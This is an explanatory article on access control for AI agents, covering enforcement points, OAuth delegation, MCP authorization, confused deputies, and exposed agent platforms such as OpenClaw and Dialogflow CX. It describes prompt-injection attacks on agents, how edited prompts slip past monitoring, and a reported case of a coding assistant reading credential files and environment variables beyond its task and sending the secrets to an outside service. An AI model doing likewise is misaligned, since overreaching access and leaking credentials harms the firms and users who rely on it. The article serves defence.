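Even if the address reaches the model's input, the firm can limit where the agent sends it. A network filter checks the destination of each outgoing connection, and sometimes its content, before allowing or blocking it. If the filter allows connections only to the firm's own systems, injected text can't make the agent upload the address to an unknown website. But the filter won't stop the agent from writing the address in its reply to customer 512, because replying to customers is the agent's job.

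An agent can leak data through services it needs for its work. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes agents that had to show reviewers a screenshot of each finished fix. GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, accepts image uploads for reviews only through the browser. The agents worked from the command line, so some of them posted the images in public repositories instead. The security company Glow Labs found more than 13,000 such images from over 300 organisations, including customer billing records.

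Blocking GitHub would have stopped the uploads, but also the developers' ordinary work. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, so a filter would have had to tell the company's repositories from personal ones on the same site. Zhou and Zhang discuss finer controls of this kind. One system, ceLLMate, intercepts a browser agent's web requests and links them to actions such as making a purchase.

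Every enforcement point can work as designed and a restriction can still disappear between two of them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues the agent a credential that merely permits sending mail. When the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers the message. Their condition for avoiding this is that everything the controls allow must lie within what the policy permits:

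effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy permits

The controls may be stricter than the policy, at the cost of some useful work, but never looser.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not enforcement

The firm could instead write in the agent's instructions that it must discuss only the customer who opened the ticket. But the model may not follow this instruction, and nothing blocks the forbidden call if the model generates it. An attacker can also try repeatedly with different wordings, which can change the model's response but not the result of a row-level rule.

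Models have become much better at reading permissions. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a policy, a proposed operation and evidence about who had authorised it, then asked whether to allow the operation. In one set of tests the operation stayed the same and only the evidence changed, so a model that always refused would get half the answers wrong. Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judged all 160 cases correctly.

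A larger set came from public examples for two policy engines, which are programs that compute permissions from formal rules:

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Qwen3.5-27B approved only one forbidden request, which let a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it. Adding a second reviewer removed that error but blocked 171 more legitimate requests. The tests treated the engines' answers as correct, so where a firm has already written its policy as formal rules, replacing the engine with a model can only add mistakes. A model reviewer makes more sense for policies that exist only in prose. The tests varied the permissions but did not include an attacker trying to mislead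 the reviewer.

*EAIR* (2026) tested whether agents make up for a missing access check. One agent passed a request to a specialist agent whose tool returned restricted fields to any caller. The specialist could ask whether the requester was authorised, but it did so in six of 90 trials across ten models, each time after it had read the data. Restricted information reached the requester in 70 trials according to a judge that had to quote its evidence, and in 32 according to a search for exact marker strings. The researchers made the system vulnerable on purpose, for instance by telling the specialist to trust the other agent, so the figures don't measure how often such leaks happen in real companies.

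Results also vary from one kind of rule to another. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests models on conflicting instructions of different priority. GPT-5.4 scored 100 on authorisation of both capabilities and parameters, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.6 on capabilities and 95.7 on parameters, and Kimi K2.5 scored 66.7 and 84.9. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an attacking model could adjust its approach over several turns. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to protect a session secret in 38 of 60 attempts, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. When the attacker faked authority instead, Claude failed in none of 60 attempts, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Gemini in 47. A firm that chose its model based on only one of these two attacks could be badly exposed to the other.

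A further disadvantage of a prompt rule is that the model may still disclose forbidden data that is already in its input. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two small models documents from a medical system, parts of which were restricted according to the user's permission level. With no rule, both models disclosed restricted information in about 97% of cases. A rule in the prompt cut this to 9% for Llama 3.1 8B but only to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama's rate rose to 14% when the researchers added prompt injections. They think the rule is hard to enforce because permitted and forbidden content become entangled inside the model. The better version of their method, which adjusts the model's internal activity, reduced disclosure to between 0 and 2.5%, but they present it as an addition to access control, not a replacement. Larger models would probably do better, but *CI-Work*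 (2026) tested nine leading models on office tasks and found that they still passed on information they should have withheld in 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.9% (Grok-3) of cases.

Models can also become less reliable at enforcing access rules as the policy gets longer. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) added four roles to each of 233 databases and asked models to write a query only if the user's role covered every table and column it needed. On the simpler of two collections, GPT-4o-mini refused 71% of the forbidden questions when it wrote and judged the query in one step, and 86% when a second model call checked the query. On the harder collection, the two-step version's score, which combines missed and wrong refusals and is 1 when perfect, fell from 0.90 for short policies to 0.69 for long ones. These models are old now, but the researchers' answer key came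 from an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns with the role, and such a program doesn't get worse as the policy gets longer.

### Credentials within the agent's reach

All the checks so far depend on the agent using its own credentials. If it finds and uses another principal's password, the database treats it as that principal and applies that principal's role.

Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports a leak that involved no attacker. A quality engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions pointed it to a file containing an access token for the code repository. The file also held production passwords, a token for the internal personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant opened the whole file and sent its contents to the outside AI service it relied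 on. When it later worked in a copy of the project without the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs on the machine can read) and exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials.

The assistant needed only one token, but it had access to everything those passwords opened, whatever role the company had intended for it. The report doesn't say that anyone misused the passwords, but an attacker who steered the assistant could have.

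Such passwords are not rare. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* describes how the coding agent saved commands that users had permanently approved, including any passwords in them. The security company Apiiro found 1,379 different secrets in copies of this settings file on public GitHub pages, but did not test whether they still worked. The secrets included 122 administrative keys for Supabase, the database service that Moltbook used. These keys bypass row-level rules, so even a carefully protected database is open to an agent that finds one.

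The remedy is to keep credentials where the agent can't read them. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which a separate program holds the credentials, checks each request and carries out the permitted ones itself, so the agent never receives a password it could copy or use elsewhere.

A restriction also has to apply to every route to the data. In another case Udinmwen reports, a company's official connection to Confluence, a documentation system, seemed to stop an assistant from reading internal pages. An employee asked whether a personal access token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The block was on the connection, and Confluence still accepted the employee's token.

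### Checking at every call

Checking the support agent's permissions once, at the start of a session, and reusing the answer is faster than checking every call, but it misses later changes. Suppose the session starts at 9:00, and at 9:20 a manager moves the ticket to the legal department and withdraws the agent's access. The agent can keep reading the customer's records until the session ends, which could be hours later for a long task. A check at the start also can't cover the arguments of later calls, because the model hasn't generated them yet.

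Checking permissions on every call takes time, so systems often store recent decisions and reuse them. An agent whose access has been withdrawn can then keep using it until the stored decision expires. If the enforcement point stores decisions for 60 seconds, the agent loses access within a minute. If the database accepts any credential that hasn't expired, the agent can keep access for up to an hour under the 15- to 60-minute credential lifetimes that AWS recommends.

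Some limits depend on what has happened since the session began. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two other agents and allows each to buy one. Each agent stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve it in a single step, so that none is left for the second agent.

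A lost reply can cause the same error. If the shop's confirmation doesn't arrive, the agent can't tell whether the purchase went through, and it may buy a second item by trying again. Ordinary software solves this by giving both attempts the same identification number, so the shop can recognise the repeat. An agent may instead make a new plan and order from a different shop, which has no record of the first attempt.

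The system also has to repeat the check just before it acts. An email that a manager approved in the evening may wait in a queue until morning, and by then the manager may have withdrawn the approval or the recipient may have changed employers.

Even an immediate check can't undo what the agent has already done. Withdrawing access blocks the next read, but a record the agent read earlier remains in the model's input until the program removes it or ends the session. Cancelling the agent's credential doesn't cancel an order it has already placed, and nobody can take back an address that customer 512 has received.

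## Whose permissions an agent uses when it acts for someone

When an employee gives an agent a job, the enforcement point could check each request against the employee's permissions, the agent's permissions, or only the permissions they share.

### One ticket under three arrangements

Suppose a trainee asks the firm's support agent to answer a ticket from customer 512, and the ticket contains hidden text. The trainee works on the North region and may read 8,000 customer records there, as well as her own payslips. The agent's Support role lets it read all 100,000 customer records but no payslips.

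The agent could borrow the trainee's full permissions and do anything she can. It could use only its own. Or the firm could require the agent, the user and the task all to allow a request:

P(request) = P(agent) ∩ P(user) ∩ P(task)

Each P is a set of permissions, and the intersection (∩) contains only the permissions that are in every set. P(agent) comes from the agent's role, P(user) from the trainee's roles, and P(task) from the ticket, which concerns only customer 512.

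| Request generated during the job | Trainee's permissions | Agent's permissions | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer 512's orders | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open the trainee's payslip | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Read the address of customer 48,212, in the South | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the address of customer 733, in the North | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

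If the agent uses the trainee's permissions, it can reach data that has nothing to do with tickets. If it uses its own, the trainee can get around her regional limit by asking about customer 48,212, even without hidden text. Allowing only the access that the agent and trainee both have fixes both problems but still leaves 8,000 records within reach. Further limiting access to what the task needs reduces that to one record.

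The intersection also blocks some reasonable requests. If the trainee asks how many customers nationwide have reported the same fault, the agent can count only those in the North, and she may not realise that the number is incomplete. The firm could give her permission to use a separate tool that returns the national count without any customer records.

AWS recommends setting broad limits in the agent's role, limits for a single task in its temporary credentials, and the user's limits at the system that holds the data. A gateway that connects agents to many systems needs a role broad enough for all of them, so AWS has the gateway pass on the user's identity to let each system apply that user's permissions. If a system ignores the identity, only the gateway's broad role limits the request.

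### The confused deputy

Letting a program use its own broad permissions to serve people who have fewer is an old mistake. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there, including the billing file. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions rather than the customer's, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

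The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse to put debugging output in its own directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy points out that the code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong only when the compiler got its extra permission.

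Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to indicate whose authority it is using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for an output file, and the compiler would have its own for the statistics file, so a customer could not direct output to the billing file just by typing its name.

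An agent can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose the firm offers all staff a personnel assistant that runs under one account with access to every personnel file. When an employee asks what a colleague earns, the database checks the assistant's permissions rather than the employee's and returns the salary. The security company Corgea describes the same flaw in tool servers that use their own broad permissions for every caller. An agent is arguably more vulnerable than the compiler, because a language model mixes instructions with outside text, while the compiler kept its own code separate from the customer's file name.

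The intersection would have protected Tymshare's billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, because the customer could not write to that file either. The support agent has a similar problem with its audit log, which the trainee must not be able to edit. The firm can solve this by having the program around the model write the log with a separate credential, while still checking the model's requests against the intersection.

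### Delegated access with OAuth

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give a program limited access to a service without giving it their password. With the extension for exchanging tokens, the trainee's request could work like this:

1. The agent's program sends the trainee's browser to the firm's authorisation server, which checks identities and issues tokens. She logs in there.
2. The server shows her which agent is asking and which scopes it wants. A scope is a named portion of access, such as "read customer records". She consents.
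3. The server returns a one-time code, which the program exchanges for a short-lived access token. The token names the trainee as its subject, the agent as the actor, and the ticket system as the service it is for. It also lists the scopes and the expiry time.
4. The agent's program presents the token with each request. The ticket system checks the token and the trainee's own permissions.
5. When the ticket system needs data from the customer database, it asks the authorisation server to exchange the token for a narrower one that works only there.
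6. The tokens expire, or the trainee or an administrator revokes the agent's access sooner.

OAuth doesn't guarantee that a token will name the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity, from impersonation, where a service can't tell the agent from the user. If an agent impersonated a trainee to read a record, the database log would show that the trainee had read it herself. The authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both the user and the agent. A token can also specify who may act for the user, so that the server can refuse an exchange requested by any other program. The server should make the requesting program prove its identity, or anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

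An agent can get more access than it needs if it requests one token for several services, because every scope then applies at every service. If it requests read and write scopes for the ticket system and the customer database, it is asking to read and write in both, even if it needs write access only to the ticket system.

Revoking a token doesn't automatically cancel a new one obtained in exchange for it, because the exchange doesn't link the two. The new token lasts 60 seconds in one of Jones and colleagues' examples and an hour in another. If the trainee revokes access at 10:00, just after an exchange, the agent's request could still reach the database until 10:01 with the shorter token, or until almost 11:00 with the longer one.

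Consent doesn't limit the agent to the task either. The trainee agreed to let it "read customer records", not just the record for customer 512, so the database still needs its own rule restricting the session to that customer.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits. A tool provider runs an MCP server, and the program around the model connects to it as a client. The current authorization rules are in MCP's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July 2026. The next version is due on 30 March 2027.

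Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a company can't assume that an MCP server checks anyone's permissions. MCP's authorisation rules cover servers that clients reach over the web. Programs that communicate with a server on the same machine through its standard input and output should take credentials from the environment. The agent may then be able to read passwords, as in Udinmwen's case of the coding assistant that read environment variables.

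When a web server uses authorisation, the rules follow a draft of OAuth 2.1. The client must specify which server it wants a token for and send the token with every request. The server must reject tokens meant for any other service and must never forward the client's token. To get data from another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also recommends short-lived tokens.

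The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why the rules forbid forwarding tokens, even though it would be simpler. The receiving service's logs may show the wrong caller, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token without checking which service it was issued for, an attacker who takes over one of them can use the token to access the others.

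Another rule deals with confused deputies. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. The service can't tell these clients apart, and it may skip its consent page because the user has already approved that identity. The MCP server must therefore get the user's consent for each new client, on a page that shows the client's name, the scopes it requests and where the tokens will go.

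Clients should request only the scopes they need. If the server doesn't specify any, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. Under the protocol, that list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but a developer who lists every scope will grant them all by default.

When a later request needs more access, the server should name the missing scopes, and the client can ask for a new token. MCP's term for this is step-up authorization. It adds permissions, whereas step-up authentication checks the user's identity again. The client should request its earlier scopes along with the new ones, which avoids repeated prompts but lets permissions accumulate. For example, an agent that needed write access for one step at 9:05 may still have it at 11:00.

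An extension listed as stable on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog lets companies skip the individual consent pages and grant access to MCP servers centrally, through employees' existing login system. This spares employees from approving requests they may not understand, but if an administrator sets a scope too broadly, every employee's agent could get too much access.

### Chains of agents

Agents can pass work to other agents. Suppose the support agent asks a refund agent to calculate what the firm owes customer 512. The refund agent should receive no more access than the support agent had for this ticket, and preferably less:

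P(hand-off k) = P(hand-off k − 1) ∩ P(agent k) ∩ P(subtask k)

The support agent can read customer 512's address, orders and earlier tickets. The refund agent needs only that customer's orders, so it can read only those, even if its own role covers every order in the firm. An attacker therefore can't use hidden text to gain access by making an agent with few permissions ask one with more for help.

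The record should also show who made the original request. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, a token can keep the trainee as its subject, name the refund agent as the current actor and list the support agent as an earlier actor. An investigator can then trace a refund back to the trainee's request.

Under the standard, however, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The firm therefore couldn't use this list to block refunds whenever an agent that reads outside email was in the chain. Such a block would be a useful defence, because the refund agent may be following an attacker's instructions passed on by the email agent.

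Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges. Their draft proposes six alternatives, some of which disclose the full chain and some only part of it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds a similar gap for agents that work across company boundaries. A firm that runs all its agents through one authorisation server can set its own rules, but the trainee's name may disappear from the record once the work reaches another company.

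### When no user is present

When an agent compiles a nightly report at 2 a.m., no user is there to log in or consent. The agent can instead use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens after the user has left. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) considers refresh tokens particularly important for agents that keep working long after a user's first request. The user's permissions can still limit the agent if each system looks up the current ones. But a thief can use a stolen refresh token for longer than an ordinary access token. If the user leaves the firm, either the report stops or it keeps running on the authority of someone who no longer works there.

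The agent can instead act on its own behalf, with its own credential. There is then no P(user), so all limits have to come from its role and the task. The software must not treat a missing user as one with unlimited permissions. For the nightly report, the firm would need to define a narrow role and check who may read the result, since no user's permissions limited what went into it.

If such an agent needs another scope, MCP allows its client either to request it or to abort. Unless a person reviews the request, aborting and leaving the job until morning is safer, because an automatic grant could let injected text widen the agent's access.

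The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard way yet to handle whose permissions an agent uses when it acts for someone. The MCP blog describes the protocol's authorisation as "built around a person approving access in a browser". According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap from November, existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens, and a working group on agent identity is being formed.

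### Separate principals or extensions of a user

Designers disagree about whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a running program that needs exactly one identifier and its own credentials, which the language model must not be able to access. Its authors come from companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also proposes independent identities. A separate identity lets an administrator disable the agent without locking out its user, and it gives a scheduled agent an identity even when nobody is present.

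The case for treating an agent as an extension of its user is strongest when it assists only one employee. The firm already maintains that employee's permissions, removes them when she leaves and holds her responsible for her work. Giving every assistant a separate role could add thousands of principals for administrators to review. Any permission an assistant has beyond its user's could also make it a confused deputy. The draft *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) starts from agents acting on behalf of users and combines OAuth extensions that cover evidence of consent and chains of delegation.

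The two approaches are partly compatible, since Kasselman and colleagues also want access decisions to consider the user's identity and the audit trail to record it. Treating the user and the agent as separate principals seems the better default, because a system that can identify both can still restrict the agent to what its user may do. If the log names only the user, nobody can tell afterwards which actions the agent took.

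Experts also disagree about how much new work this requires. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by a co-author of Kasselman's draft, argues that the necessary standards exist and only need to be combined. That is plausible for one agent serving one user, but less so for chains, where Prasad and McGuinness identify missing rules. Kasselman and colleagues also leave out of scope how to translate a task written in ordinary language into the permissions it needs, although the intersection formula depends on that translation for P(task).

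In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for public comment on many of the same problems, including how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf and how to link the agent's identity to a human's when a person has to authorise an action. They also asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to ensure that nobody can later deny the action or the human authorisation behind it.

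They also asked how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from many pieces of data. Checking each piece against the intersection doesn't settle this. The trainee is allowed to read any of the 8,000 records in the North, and the firm may have thought that safe because nobody would read them all. If she asks an agent for a list of every customer in debt, it could go through all 8,000 in minutes.

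## What a management interface controls, and what happened when it was exposed

Administrators use a management interface to set the firm's role table, its rule about ticket numbers and the limit on the support agent's permissions. An attacker who controls that interface can change all three.

### What an attacker gains from each setting

An agent's configuration covers eight kinds of setting. The examples use the same firm.

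| Setting | What an attacker could do | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Add a line telling the finance agent to copy its reports to an outside address | Influence over every conversation |
| Model | Replace it with a weaker model or one on the attacker's server | An agent that is easier to steer, or a copy of everything it reads |
| Tools | Add an upload tool, or point an existing tool at another address | New actions and a way to take data out |
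| Permissions | Give the support agent the Finance role | More data and more operations |
| Stored credentials | Copy the database key | Access that no longer depends on the agent |
| Memory | Save a false bank account for a supplier | Influence that lasts into later sessions |
| Logging | Switch it off | More time, and less evidence afterwards |
| Approval rules | Remove the second approver | Changes or actions that a person would have stopped |

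MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, found several of these weaknesses in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. OpenClaw kept the credentials for connected services in its configuration file. Its memory stored text from web pages alongside the user's commands, with no trust labels or expiry dates. An intruder who could edit the configuration could also turn off user confirmation of actions.

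A firm can reverse most changes more easily than it can recover from stolen credentials. It can restore old instructions in a minute, but a copied database key keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the firm has shut the agent down.

### Why monitoring can miss an edited prompt

Ordinary software monitoring raises an alert when a program file changes, an unknown process starts, or errors or response times jump. But many agents' instructions are text in a database, which the program loads at the start of each conversation, so someone can change them without triggering these alerts. Suppose someone adds a sentence telling the support agent to recommend a particular repair shop. The database handles a routine write, and the same program calls the same model with the same tools. Replies arrive at the usual speed and without errors. Only their wording changes, which is hard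 to detect because a language model's wording varies anyway.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". This isn't always true, because a database can record every write if that feature is turned on. The firm could also save every version of the prompt and log a fingerprint of the current one with each session. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. The firm could then send an alert whenever the fingerprint didn't match the approved version. These records must be stored where people who edit the agent can't write to them.

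Checking the current instructions isn't enough, because an attacker can change them for an hour and then put the old text back.

### Whoever can edit an agent can use its permissions

Suppose a copywriter at the firm can't open invoices but can edit the finance agent's instructions to keep its messages to suppliers polite. She could tell the agent to include the details of each invoice in a summary that she receives. She could also have it draft payments to the wrong account. The enforcement point would allow the agent's requests, because its role includes reading invoices and drafting payments.

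So an editor e can use at least these permissions:

reach(e) ⊇ P(e) ∪ ⋃ P(a), taken over every agent a that e can edit

P(e) contains the editor's own permissions, and P(a) contains an agent's permissions. The firm must therefore guard the right to edit an agent at least as strictly as it guards the agent's strongest permission. If a person needs a hardware key and a colleague's approval to release a payment, then anyone editing an agent that can release payments should need both as well, because an attacker could otherwise avoid those checks by editing the agent.

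Limiting the agent to the permissions of whoever is using it would not prevent this. The copywriter would gain nothing in her own sessions, but her instructions would run with the finance manager's permissions whenever the manager used the agent. Limits on the task help more, though they still leave room for a serious leak. With the rule about ticket numbers in place, someone who edits the support agent's instructions can reach only the customers who open tickets, perhaps 3,000 in a month instead of all 100,000 at once.

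A change to the opening hours on the chat page is harmless if the text never reaches the model. But anything in the model's input can act as an instruction, even a paragraph about tone, so software can't reliably limit a copywriter to changing the style.

Some products don't treat editing an agent as a separate privilege. ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, calls its workflows playbooks. According to its *Agentic Playbooks user roles*, anyone who can already write playbooks can add AI agents to them without a separate role. An administrator who granted that right years ago, for workflows without language models, may not have had agents in mind. In an older edition of Dialogflow, Google's chatbot service, edit rights extend beyond the chatbot. Google Cloud's *Access control* explains that adding someone as a Developer of one chatbot in the Dialogflow console makes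 that person an editor of the whole project, a container for a customer's Google Cloud resources.

### Four flaws in Dialogflow CX

An editor can gain even more if the platform has a flaw. Between February 2025 and June 2026, Google fixed four flaws in Dialogflow CX, the newer edition of Dialogflow, which companies use to build chatbots and voice assistants for customer service. The flaws let someone with limited rights do more than those rights should have allowed.

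| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the attacker could reach | Fixed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-12952 | Right to edit webhooks | Resources across the project | February 2025 | December 2025 |
| Tenable's finding | Right to edit tools | Functions in other Google services | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-4764 | An account with certain roles | Possibly the whole project | March 2026 | May 2026 |
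| Rogue Agent | Right to edit one agent's playbooks | Other agents in the project | June 2026 | July 2026 |

The two flaws from 2025 are cases of the confused deputy. Dialogflow has its own account with broad permissions in several Google services. (Google calls this account a "service agent", but no language model is involved.) A webhook is a web address that the chatbot calls during a conversation. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-12952 Detail* (2025), developers who could edit a webhook could make those calls use the account's access token, which extended their rights from one agent to the whole project.

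Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* describes a similar problem involving tools and a different kind of token. Someone with permission to edit an agent's tools could run functions in other Google services without permission to run them. Tenable reported the flaw on 10 June 2025, and Google marked it as fixed on 11 October. The advisory's text calls the flaw critical but its risk rating is low, and it doesn't explain why.

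Google has since reduced the role of the shared account. According to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*, the company discontinued the account's access tokens for tools and webhooks in June 2025 and began letting customers configure service accounts for both in October. A customer can therefore choose an account with only the permissions a tool needs.

CVE-2026-4764 was a flaw in how Dialogflow CX imported playbooks, which are sets of steps for a conversation. Importing a playbook from a file is another way to edit an agent, but Dialogflow didn't properly check whether the user was authorised to do it. NIST's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* (2026) gives Google's severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and the patch date of 15 March 2026. Google announced the flaw in its release notes on 7 May, and the catalogue entry followed on 11 June. GCVE's *Privilege Escalation in Dialogflow CX via Playbook Import*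 (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists exploitation as "none".

An administrator who restricts editing in the console but not import leaves a way around the restriction. For the newer CX Agent Studio, Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* lists import as a separate permission alongside create, update and delete.

### Rogue Agent

The security company Varonis found a flaw with a wider reach. Since April 2025, developers had been able to put code blocks, which are short Python programs, into a Dialogflow CX playbook. Anyone with permission to edit a chatbot's script could therefore also run code. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that all agents with code blocks in the same project ran them in one shared environment, which Google managed. Code from one agent could alter the environment for the others.

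Someone with edit rights on a single agent could therefore read customers' conversations with other agents and make those agents ask for passwords. The shared environment also had open internet access and was outside the network barrier that customers can put around their projects, so the barrier would not have stopped the data from leaving.

The attacker could then restore the original playbook. The console would look normal while the altered environment kept running, and Google's logs didn't record the alteration.

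Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and Varonis published its findings on 7 July. Google told Axios that it had "no known indication of customer compromise" (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026), and Varonis knew of no attacks either. These statements are less reassuring than usual because the logs would not have recorded the most important step. The logs did record playbook updates, so Varonis and Google recommend that customers check past updates for suspicious ones.

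eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) found no CVE number or separate Google advisory for Rogue Agent. Google confirmed that it had fixed an underlying issue, but the public account of how the attack spread between agents comes from Varonis, which sells data security software.

A stranger could not have used the flaw directly. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Multifactor authentication makes account takeover harder but doesn't stop an insider. A narrower role would not have helped much, since the attack needed only one permission on one agent. A second person reviewing playbook changes might have noticed the code. The firm could also have put its finance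 and support agents in separate projects, because agents shared an environment only within a project.

### Control panels on the open internet

An attacker needed an account to exploit each of the Dialogflow flaws, but anyone can open an agent's control panel if its owner puts it on the internet without a login.

OpenClaw began as Clawdbot, a project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw by the end of that week. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use, but some users did not follow that advice.

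MITRE's entry for 25 January describes a security researcher who found hundreds of control interfaces on the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the configuration file. The researcher also gained full control of the container (the closed-off environment in which the agent ran) by typing requests into the chat. Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, describes the interfaces as live administrative panels.

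Censys, a company that maps systems on the internet, counted 21,639 reachable panels on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. In February, the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys had found more than 54,000 by July.

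Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes panels that a scanner can reach and recognise from panels that a visitor can use without logging in. Censys found 21,639 panels in January by searching for their page titles, which a scanner can read whether or not a panel requires a login. Most of them still required an access token, so an ordinary visitor could not use them, but an attacker with a stolen token or a software flaw might. SecurityScorecard went further and judged that attackers could run their own programs on 12,812 of the instances it found.

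A token on the panel doesn't protect against every attack. On 1 February, MITRE recorded a flaw that let a malicious web page change the agent's configuration after the agent's owner clicked a link, because the software didn't check which website a request came from. The attacker could then turn off user confirmation and run commands on the owner's computer.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The total partly reflects how many people were looking, and 73 of the advisories came from one coordinated audit. The paper also points out that the gateway, the program that connects OpenClaw's other parts, gives an attacker access to everything it connects. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) also classifies OpenClaw's weaknesses. Its largest category, at 35.3%, is access, which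 covers failures of authentication, authorisation and privilege management.

### Intruder's scan

OpenClaw is mainly a personal assistant, but companies leave their own agent platforms open too. The security company Intruder described a scan of AI systems in an article it contributed to The Hacker News in 2026. Its researchers used certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections, to find just over 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services.

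They found more than 90 open instances of agent management platforms, including n8n and Flowise, in sectors such as government, marketing and finance. Visitors could see the agents' workflows and prompts, and an attacker could have changed the workflows or redirected traffic. On one Flowise server, visitors could see the list of stored credentials but not their values. Even without the values, an attacker could have used the tools connected to those credentials.

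Intruder also sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own computers. About 31%, or roughly 1,600, answered without asking for a login. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) explains that Ollama's interface has no built-in authentication and also lets callers download, create, copy and delete models. A stranger who can ask such a server a question may therefore also be able to delete the model that a company's agent depends on.

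Many of these projects leave authentication off by default, and some put new users straight into an account with full management rights. An owner may therefore leave a system open without having decided to.

Intruder's article ends by recommending a service the company sells for finding exposed systems. Intruder says AI infrastructure is more exposed and misconfigured than any other software it has investigated, but gives no comparable figures for other software. It also doesn't report how many agent platforms it examined in total, so readers can't calculate what share the 90 open ones represent. Those 90 do show that the problem exists in organisations that handle sensitive data.

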